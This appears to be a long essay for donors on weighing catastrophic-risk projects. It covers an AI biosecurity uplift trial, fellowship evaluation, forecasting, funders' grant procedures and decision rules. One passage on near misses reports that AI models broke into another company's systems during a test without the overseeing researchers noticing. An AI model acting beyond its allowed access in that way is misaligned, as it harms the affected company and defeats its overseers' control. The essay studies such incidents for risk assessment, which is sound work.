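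The participants were 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The task sheets gave goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

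The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

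So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The team calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting contests) to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. Both numbers were far too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, falls within the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore shows that the work is harder for novices than the forecasters thought, but not whether AI helped as much, in relative terms, as they expected.

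The tasks were also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. They were harder in other ways, since a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

How much this should change a funding decision depends on the project. Suppose a donor thought that AI tripled novices' chance of success, and that novices accounted for half of the risk from engineered pandemics. The donor now lowers the estimate from 3 times to 1.4 times. The risk from novices falls by just over half, and the total risk falls by 27%. A stockpile of respirators protects people whoever the attacker is, so it loses about 27% of its value. A project that only stops AI models from helping novices loses 80%, because the risk added by AI has fallen from 2 times the novices' risk without AI to 0.4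 times.

That revision applies to the models of mid-2025, which are now badly out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Mathematics isn't laboratory work, but the trial suggests which obstacles better models would remove. In the DNA task, models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles were physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. For a donor in December 2026, 1.4 is an old measurement, and the true figure has probably risen by an unknown amount. Repeating the trial with current models would be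 a good use of biosecurity money.

Someone could also object that novices were the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more and will come sooner. Hong and colleagues give a reason to think so in their discussion, which is that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, novices' poor results are only mildly reassuring.

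### What would the fellows have done otherwise?

Most funders of training programmes judge them by participants' later careers. MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, reports that it has supported 446 fellows in four years. It also reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups.

Figures like these depend on who answers the survey. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, utilistrutil (2024) reported that 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, replied, and that 78% of these respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

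Even a perfect survey wouldn't show what the fellows would have done without MATS. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and someone who gets in probably has other ways into the field. Economists handle the same problem with universities by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off, who should be nearly identical apart from the offer. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) does this for all 35 public universities in Texas, using their test-score cut-offs. Students who only just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those who just missed, and eventually earned 8% more.

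MATS scored its 2026 applicants and passed about 600 of them on to mentors, but comparing people just above and just below that cut-off would reveal nothing about the fellowship, because almost everyone on both sides was eventually rejected. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who got through in the usual way on the main research track.

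A better comparison is between the last person each mentor accepted and the first on the waiting list. If 80% of the accepted group and 60% of the waiting-list group ended up in AI safety, an evaluator would need about 80 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. With 30 borderline applicants per group in each cohort, that would take three cohorts. If the rates were 80% and 70%, it would take ten.

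MATS could also fill a few borderline places by lottery, as NunoSempere suggests in a footnote for fellowships in general. This would produce randomised evidence, which the field almost never has. It might lower the quality of participants only slightly if MATS can barely tell its borderline applicants apart. The score that MATS used had almost no correlation with results on a separate work test, though only 87 people took the test and they were already a highly selected group.

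The comparison would measure the effect on borderline fellows and miss any larger effect on the strongest fellows. That suits a donor who is paying for extra places, since borderline applicants would fill them.

How much a field gains from a fellowship also depends on how the fellowship helps people. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only decide which of two capable people gets a job. In that case the field gains nothing unless employers have posts they can't fill. MATS's analysis describes the survey as evidence about the upper limit of its impact, because satisfied alumni are more likely to reply.

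It is also uncertain whether the work reduces risk. MATS has listed three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) at Anthropic. Three people hardly change the average, and the larger uncertainty is about everyone else. Fellows have co-authored over 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations, so other researchers do read their work. It would be more useful to know how often a developer changed a model, or a regulator changed a rule, because of something a fellow found. The head of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, says that it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. He is in a good position to know, although the quotation comes from an advertisement for the programme. A donor could follow up by asking what developers have done differently because of Apollo's tests.

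### Near misses and smaller disasters

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that the researchers running the test hadn't known about the break-in, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

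If a theory of change includes the link "a model acts outside its limits and nobody notices in time", this is about as direct as evidence for that link can be. Nobody can now put its probability near zero. The later links, from a break-in to a catastrophe, are as uncertain as before.

A donor can decide how far a near miss should raise an overall estimate by asking how much more likely the incident was if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, and that an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't. The 10% should then rise to only about 14%, because even an alarming incident is weak evidence when it was likely either way.

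People also react to near misses. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters. Some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. If they are right, a frightening incident can both be evidence of danger and reduce it.

Smaller disasters happen often enough to be counted. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, from those that kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of humanity. Harford argues that people can observe the smaller disasters, which may provide some evidence about the larger ones.

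Extrapolating from smaller accidents is unreliable, though, because the estimate depends heavily on a rate that is hard to measure. Suppose accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes them three times rarer. An accident that kills at least a billion is six steps up, so it is 3⁶, or 729, times rarer and happens about once in 7,300 years. If each step makes accidents five times rarer, it happens about once in 156,000 years. A century of records would contain around three accidents with at least 10,000 deaths in the first case and two in the second, which is too small a difference to show which rate is right.

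The extrapolation also assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. Asteroids satisfy this fairly well because the physics is understood. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in October 2026, treats asteroids as the exception among existential risks. People have tried to estimate AI risk by extrapolating from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. The essay argues that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on the resulting percentages. Its objection doesn't extend to companies and other private decision-makers. A donor is in much the same position as a company, since a donor doesn't have to justify a grant to people who never agreed to it.

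### Asking experts

When there are no past cases to count, people ask experts. The largest forecasting tournament on the subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading each other.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

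The groups also disagreed with other authorities about which risk is greatest. A commenter noted that the superforecasters rated extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war. A donor choosing between these two causes would get opposite rankings of the risks from the superforecasters and Ord.

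There are several reasons to give the 6% little weight. The experts were more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (about 42% compared with 9%) and to drop out (51% compared with 19%). In a separate survey of the public, estimates were around a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody seems to have checked how much less.

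*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failure to agree. People who weigh evidence carefully should move closer together as they share it, but people looking for support for their existing view won't, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

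Surveys that define catastrophe differently produce very different estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then, even with rapid progress.

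Still, a model of pandemic risk needs some estimate as an input. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for the risk of a biological catastrophe, while stressing how much the two groups disagreed. The tournament is better than one person's guess because the institute defined each event, set a date and asked many people to explain their numbers, but the forecasts are still opinions, and these steps don't make them accurate.

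### Does being right about AI progress help?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all subjects, including weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate.

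In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against about another 18 months of AI progress and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

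Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports another possible defence of the forecasters, which is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a long list of misses may be a single mistake that shows up on every benchmark.

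The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the tournament data don't support the idea that people who expected faster progress are also more reliable about extinction. Only a few of those questions were about AI, which might have hidden a connection specific to AI. But a commenter on the tournament pointed out that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect the same next few years, we can't use those years to tell which side is right about 2100.

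The chance of extinction from AI is the chance that very capable systems arrive, multiplied by the chance that they cause extinction if they do. Accuracy about AI progress is evidence about the first number. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, similarly distinguishes predicting that AI will improve quickly, which turned out to be right, from predicting that it will transform the world. Todd's own scoring supports this distinction. Most forecasters, including many who had badly underestimated the technology, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

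The institute's 2026 panel put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 25% chance, with slow progress the only alternative, should have put the overall risk at 4%. If Todd's evidence raises that 25% to 75%, their estimate of the overall risk rises to 8%. That doubling is a good reason to move money towards AI safety, but the 2% and the 10% are still opinions that no benchmark score has tested.

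A donor needs a forecast of how much the risk would change if a particular project were funded, which is harder than any of these. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten, they did significantly worse on "if this, then what" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like to see what the decision caused. A forecaster that did well would show some skill at judging causes, but only in a world with far simpler rules than ours.

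## What do the main funders require before they give?

No one can yet predict how much a particular project would reduce the chance of extinction. Funders still have to approve or reject such projects, and several have described how they decide. Their procedures differ a lot in how much time is spent on each application and how many people must support it.

### Coefficient Giving's bar in global health

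Coefficient Giving has the most precise published standard, though it uses this standard mainly for global health. A grant usually has to produce at least 2,000 or so units of value per dollar, as the lead scanner did, where a unit is the value of one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At that rate, Coefficient usually won't pay more than about $50 for a year of healthy life.

The unit is based on the assumption that a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone. A dollar is therefore worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year as to someone who earns $50,000, so giving cash to the poorer person scores 100. A grant must score at least 20 times that to pass.

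To compare health grants with income grants, a funder has to decide how much income a healthy year is worth, and estimates vary widely. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income. Coefficient uses 100,000 units. A grant that buys a healthy year for $50 would score 500 at the bottom of the range and 10,000 at the top, so the value chosen can easily change whether a health grant or an income grant scores higher.

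The bar also moves, rising when staff find better things to fund and falling when more money arrives. Projects just below it aren't bad, since they might provide a healthy year of life for $55 or $60.

The standard applies to a grant's expected return, so a project that will probably fail can still pass. If a project has a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected return is 0.1 × 30,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 3,000. Coefficient values it the same as a project that is nearly certain to return 3,000. This approach is called hits-based giving. A few large successes can justify funding many projects that will probably fail. A funder who makes ten such grants of $1 million each should expect one success, worth 300,000 years of healthy life, but has a 35% chance that all ten fail (0.9 to the power of 10).

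The 10% estimate is hard to check. The project passes if its true chance of success is above 1 in 15 and fails if it is 1 in 20. If a funder makes twenty grants of this kind, the chance that all of them fail is 12% if each has a 10% chance of success, and 36% if each has a 5% chance. Even twenty straight failures would be only modest evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. Hits-based giving is right in principle, but a careless funder can use it to excuse failures for many years.

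### Coefficient Giving's standards for catastrophic risk

Coefficient says that similar principles guide all its work, but that its methods are most developed for global health. It may skip the full calculation when a grant is very small or hard to model, and many catastrophic-risk grants are hard to model.

If the eight billion people alive today have about 40 years left each, reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 32 million years of life in expectation. At the health bar of $50 per year of life, that reduction is worth $1.6 billion. A $10 million grant would therefore meet the bar if it reduced the risk by about 0.6 in a million (0.6 microdooms), even with no weight on future generations. Coefficient hasn't adopted this standard, and it would be a poor way to choose between existential-risk projects, because much cheaper reductions may be available.

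Open Philanthropy has described ranking past grants to set a bar for new ones. In November 2022 it partly paused new commitments to projects aimed at the long-term future. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) gives reasons including a growing number of projects to choose from, faster spending and a fall in the price of Meta shares. To set the new bar, staff sorted past grants into tiers, including grants by funders associated with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed. They assumed that 30% to 50% of the foundation's money would go to this kind of work and that the money would last 20 to 50 years. They then looked at which past grants they could have afforded at various budgets and, relying heavily on intuition, set the bar at the fourth tier, with exceptions for some grants in the fifth.

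A bar like this is practical because staff can usually say whether a new proposal looks better than an old one, but it doesn't show whether the old grants reduced any risk. The bar also depends on the budget and the time horizon, and a plan to spread the money over 20 to 50 years fits badly with the urgency Coefficient now expresses.

Coefficient decides on individual grants by judgement, guided by a set of criteria. For AI governance grants, these have included the theory of change, the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and the size of the budget. Staff weigh them "holistically", with no published weights. Open Philanthropy's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* includes similar considerations, along with how the grant fits with other organisations' work and any reservations about it. Coefficient decides separately how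 to divide its overall budget between different moral outlooks.

Open Philanthropy's staff also make predictions that they can later score. According to *Internal Forecasts*, they began recording explicit probabilities for events related to their grants in early 2016 and published a review of their accuracy in June 2022. This is a good habit that few funders have kept up for so long. But a grantmaker can be very good at predicting whether a group will hire a director or finish a report and still be wrong about whether the report matters.

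The process also depends on very few people. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving said that its catastrophic-risk grantmakers were each responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and that many moved more than $50 million in their first year, which is at least about $200,000 per working day. Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) describes the job as researching and identifying work to fund as well as paying for it, so grantmakers can't spend all their time checking applications.

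### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives away money with the help of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants but doesn't pay them itself. Its S-process (short for "simulation process") lets a group of assessors disagree and still arrive at a set of dollar amounts. It works like this:

1. An organisation fills in a form, which also requests a "speculation grant", a fast advance that trusted individuals can approve. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so this is the first real filter.
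2. SFF and Tallinn choose the assessors, called recommenders. They must at least skim every application that received a speculation grant, but they don't have to evaluate it fully.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant to show how much good every extra dollar would do. The main inputs are the value of the first dollar and the total at which another dollar would be worthless. The recommender can bend the line between those points, but it can never rise.
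4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, which the software highlights, and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
6. An algorithm hands out the money in steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves currently rate highest, and that recommender's curves decide which applicant gets it. The curves then update, and the algorithm repeats the step until the money runs out.

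Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end.

Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to direct and two applicants. They value the first dollar to a respirator group at 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For a policy group, the value starts at 6 units and falls to zero at $600,000.

| Money given out so far | Respirator group has | Policy group has | Value of the next dollar to each |
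|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 and 6 |
| $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 | 6 and 6 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 5 and 5 |

The first $80,000 goes to the respirator group. After that, the algorithm keeps the value of the next dollar equal for both groups. Because the policy group's curve falls more slowly, it gets five dollars for every dollar that goes to the respirator group. The recommender estimates that the final even split does 1.3 million units of good, compared with 1 million if either group had received everything.

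The shape of the curve affects how much an applicant receives. If the respirator group says it could use only $100,000, and the recommender draws a straight line to zero at that point, the group gets about $55,000. If it describes a second project and asks for $200,000, it gets the $100,000 it originally needed. A careful recommender can bend the curve to correct for this, but the method still gives applicants a reason to think of more ways to spend money.

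Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations totalling $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million planned. The median was about $240,000, and the largest was $2 million. About $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. Twelve recommenders took part, six on the main track and three each on tracks about freedom and fairness. A simulated thirteenth used the average of the others' curves.

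That average has only a small role, and the rest of the system favours projects that at least one person is excited about. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, a grant that two recommenders publicly disowned and a committee vote would probably have rejected.

Whether one enthusiast should be enough to fund a project depends on whether it is worse to fund a bad project or to miss a good one. Suppose twelve people assess a worthless project, and each independently has a 5% chance of badly overrating it. The chance that at least one of them does is 46%, and the chance that at least two do is 12%. Now suppose the project is brilliant but strange, so each person has only a 10% chance of seeing its merits. The chance that at least one person sees them is 72%, but the chance that at least two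 do is only 34%. A funder looking for rare hits should require only one enthusiast when the worst outcome is wasted money. That rule is much less suitable for projects that could increase existential risk, because the most optimistic assessor is then the one most likely to be wrong.

The results also depend on which recommenders assess the applications. SFF recommended $54,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025, though most of the second sum was a matching pledge. Its recommendation for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, fell from $113,000 to $30,000. Changes in applicants' plans and the 80% growth in the total budget could also explain these differences. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) encourages rejected applicants to try again partly because new recommenders bring different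 views. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project is bad.

SFF learns little about how its grants turn out. It generally doesn't track grantees after a grant, although whoever funds the grant may ask for reports. It gives feedback only to applicants who receive a recommendation. A round takes six to eight months, and the next has some new recommenders, who get the list of past grants but no systematic record of which ones worked.

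### One hour or two stages

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants to individuals, works much faster. One fund manager takes charge of an application, weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, which has ranged from 2.0 to 2.9. NunoSempere estimates the time spent at around an hour per grant.

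Spending only an hour on an application can be reasonable when the grant is small. If a second hour costs $100 and improves the expected value of a $30,000 grant by 1%, or $300, it is worth spending, provided somebody has the time. Most of the fund's managers have been part-time, and an extra hour on one application may mean that another waits a month. NunoSempere fairly concludes that an evaluator with more time per grant should be able to find better ones, and so shouldn't simply defer to the fund.

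Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs several funds. Its *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation. In the early stage, the team examines the key premises behind a grant, what would happen without it, how competent the people are and why it might fail. In the later stage, the team tries to resolve any open questions, settles the budget and makes concrete predictions. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two team members regard it as exceptional.

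The donor then gets a written report with the predictions, a plan for monitoring progress and the best case against the grant. Including the case against is unusual, and it probably improves the decision more than another page of supporting evidence would. After paying the grant, staff check in regularly and consider whether they would make the same grant again. They investigate afresh before renewing it.

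Longview shares most of this material only with its donors, so outsiders usually have to trust its description. Giving What We Can (2023), which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, did examine Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund with access to internal documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. It recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of Giving What We Can's own fund for catastrophic risks. The review is decent evidence that Longview's reasoning holds up when a sympathetic outsider reads it, but not that the grants lowered any risk.

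| | Coefficient Giving, catastrophic risk | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | Undisclosed; over $10 million a year per grantmaker | Median about $240,000 in 2025 | Small, many to individuals | Undisclosed |
| Time spent on each | Undisclosed | At least a skim; six to eight months per round | About an hour | Two stages; hours undisclosed |
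| Who decides | Specialist staff | Recommenders, an algorithm and Tallinn | One manager, plus any colleagues who score it | Two staff members, then the donor |
| Evidence asked for | Theory of change, track record, judgement, risks, budget | A standard form; each recommender decides what else to check | An application; no shared criteria | Counterfactual, people, track record, reasons it might fail |
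| Are estimates published? | No current numerical bar | Dollar amounts, but not usually the curves | The scoring scale; individual scores undisclosed | Predictions go to donors |
| Are past grants evaluated? | Staff score their forecasts; one review published in 2022 | Not generally tracked | Undisclosed | Regular check-ins; results undisclosed |

NunoSempere has some unpublished research on the Long-Term Future Fund's past grants and thinks the fund's record isn't great. Readers can't judge whether that is fair without seeing the research.

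### Green-Lowe's complaint

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published a long attack on how these funders work. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, and he had asked all four funders for money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 for the centre in 2024. The other three turned it down, and by the time he published he could no longer pay any staff. He therefore had an obvious interest in the argument, though he sent the funders an advance copy so that they could correct factual errors.

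He also had relevant experience from five years at an organisation that ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties each year. Applicants knew the criteria beforehand. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored what couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results.

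He found nothing like this in AI safety. In its final letter to him, Open Philanthropy praised the centre's policy ideas, doubted its political skills and said its counterfactual impact didn't clear an "especially high bar". It didn't explain in the letter where the bar was or how staff had measured the centre against it. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection, and one of its managers told him the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately employs people with different principles.

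Green-Lowe thinks informal judgement lets grantmakers fund whatever feels familiar. He looked up the staff of five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also found about four people with a research background for every one with a background in political advocacy. Across US AI governance, he counted about three researchers per advocate. He considers this ratio backwards, because the field already has more good policy ideas than people to turn them into bills and argue for them.

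He is more worried that grantmakers can't learn from their mistakes, because they can rarely see whether a paper they funded changed what anyone with power did. Experience may therefore make them more confident but no more accurate.

### Would written rubrics help?

Green-Lowe wants funders to publish criteria, give each one a weight and score every application. Staff could override the total score if they explained why. He estimates that half a percent of the grant budget would pay for a couple of full-time employees to design the system, which is cheap if the current method wastes even a few percent of the budget.

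One grantmaker objected to Green-Lowe that applicants would chase the points. If a rubric counted meetings with congressional offices, advocates would arrange hundreds of them with junior staff who have no influence. Green-Lowe replies that the funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants don't become dirtier because the inspector's checklist is public. His argument is weakest in this comparison. Clean floors and working refrigerators are most of what food safety consists of, just as an apartment is most of what a homeless person needs, but a meeting is many uncertain steps away from preventing a catastrophe. Activity tends to be the easiest thing to score in this field, so rubrics reward it.

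Scoring can also work against hits because, as NunoSempere objects, scores aren't proportional to value. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth ten points each. A steady policy group scores 7 on everything, for a total of 35. A long shot scores 10 for the size of the possible benefit and 4 on the rest, for a total of 26. If the long shot would do 100 times as much good and has a tenth of the chance of succeeding, it is ten times as valuable in expectation, yet it scores nine points lower. A logarithmic scale like 80,000 Hours' would fix this, but most ordinary foundations' rubrics simply add up points.

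Direct estimates of risk reduction would avoid both problems if anyone could make them reliably. A Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects by microdooms per dollar, but later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to use qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe answers that funders who can't estimate a grant's effect to within a factor of ten shouldn't pick between grants, and should fund every plausible project in the best category, which he says is advocacy. That doesn't follow, because if nobody can estimate the effect of single grants, it is hard to see how he can be so sure how whole categories rank.

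His charge of bias towards research is partly right. The Long-Term Future Fund once published twenty hypothetical grants to illustrate its priorities, and none was for direct political advocacy. But Open Philanthropy's letter gave a practical reason for being stricter with lobbying groups. Gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment, so donors have less money available for them. And the Survival and Flourishing Fund does support advocacy. In 2025 it recommended about $2.9 million in total for the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, all of which campaign for AI policy. It had no common rubric, and recommended these grants because some of its recommenders happened to value such work.

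Green-Lowe's argument that funders should write down their reasoning is stronger. He probably overstates how informal they are, since Coefficient records forecasts and Longview writes out the case against its own recommendations. But he couldn't tell from the outside whether any funder had done this for the applications it rejected, and an unexamined prejudice would do the most damage in rejections. A funder could write a few sentences on each serious proposal it rejects, giving the main reason and predicting what the group will achieve without the grant. This would take perhaps half an hour, and the funder could check the notes two years later to see which groups had done better than expected.

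Funders could also measure how arbitrary their judgement is. Two grantmakers could independently score the same fifty applications and each list the ten they would fund. If they picked at random, their lists would share two applications on average. If the lists actually shared three, funding would depend mostly on which grantmaker read the application, and Green-Lowe's case for common criteria would be much stronger. With an overlap of eight, the grantmakers would at least be applying a common standard, which others could ask them to write down.

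## How should one choose when probabilities cannot be pinned down?

Two grantmakers can score the same application very differently if one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 20%. No evidence available today would force either of them to change their estimate, but they still have to decide what to fund. Some decision rules avoid this disagreement by not using probabilities, while others use them but give less weight to estimates that look unreliable.

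### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk. Someone planning for asteroids roughly does too, since astronomers can count craters and track orbits. Someone asking whether a government will secretly build a contagious weapon faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, because the possibilities are clear enough but nobody has a sound basis for the odds.

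*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, the model that connects causes to outcomes, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results. AI risk has all three problems, since people disagree about what would make an advanced system dangerous, how likely that is, and how much future generations count.

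A bad model can do more damage than bad probabilities. World3, the computer model behind the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* study, projected a collapse partly because it left out how people respond to rising prices, an omission that more precise inputs wouldn't have fixed. Its critics argued that someone using it in the late nineteenth century would have predicted a catastrophe for the twentieth.

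Lempert and colleagues expect that when people disagree about policy, those with a stake in the decision will choose whatever probabilities support the outcome they already want. More than twenty years later, Lempert still argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that relying on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

### Three rules, three answers

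Suppose a donor worried about engineered pandemics is choosing between a campaign for a treaty on dangerous research (A), a stockpile of respirators (B), and smaller versions of both (C). The results depend on whether governments are receptive, indifferent or hostile to the treaty. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units of good.

| Strategy | Receptive | Indifferent | Hostile | Expected value at 60/20/20 | Worst result | Largest regret |
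|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treaty campaign | 10 | 0 | −2 | **5.6** | −2 | 5 |
| B: respirators | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | **3** | 6 |
| C: some of each | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 | **4** |

A donor who assigns a 60% probability to governments being receptive, and 20% to each of the other two scenarios, gets the highest expected value from A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 5.6. Choosing by expected value assumes that the probabilities are reliable enough to use in this calculation, and that a gamble is worth its average result however widely the results vary.

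Someone who refuses to use probabilities might instead choose the strategy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. Here that is B, which never yields less than 3. Maximin considers only the worst case, however unlikely it is. If A yielded 1,000 with receptive governments instead of 10, its expected value would be about 600, but a maximin donor would still buy respirators, giving up more than 99% of the expected value. For extinction risks, maximin often gives no answer, because under nearly any strategy there is some scenario in which everyone dies, so the worst cases are equally bad.

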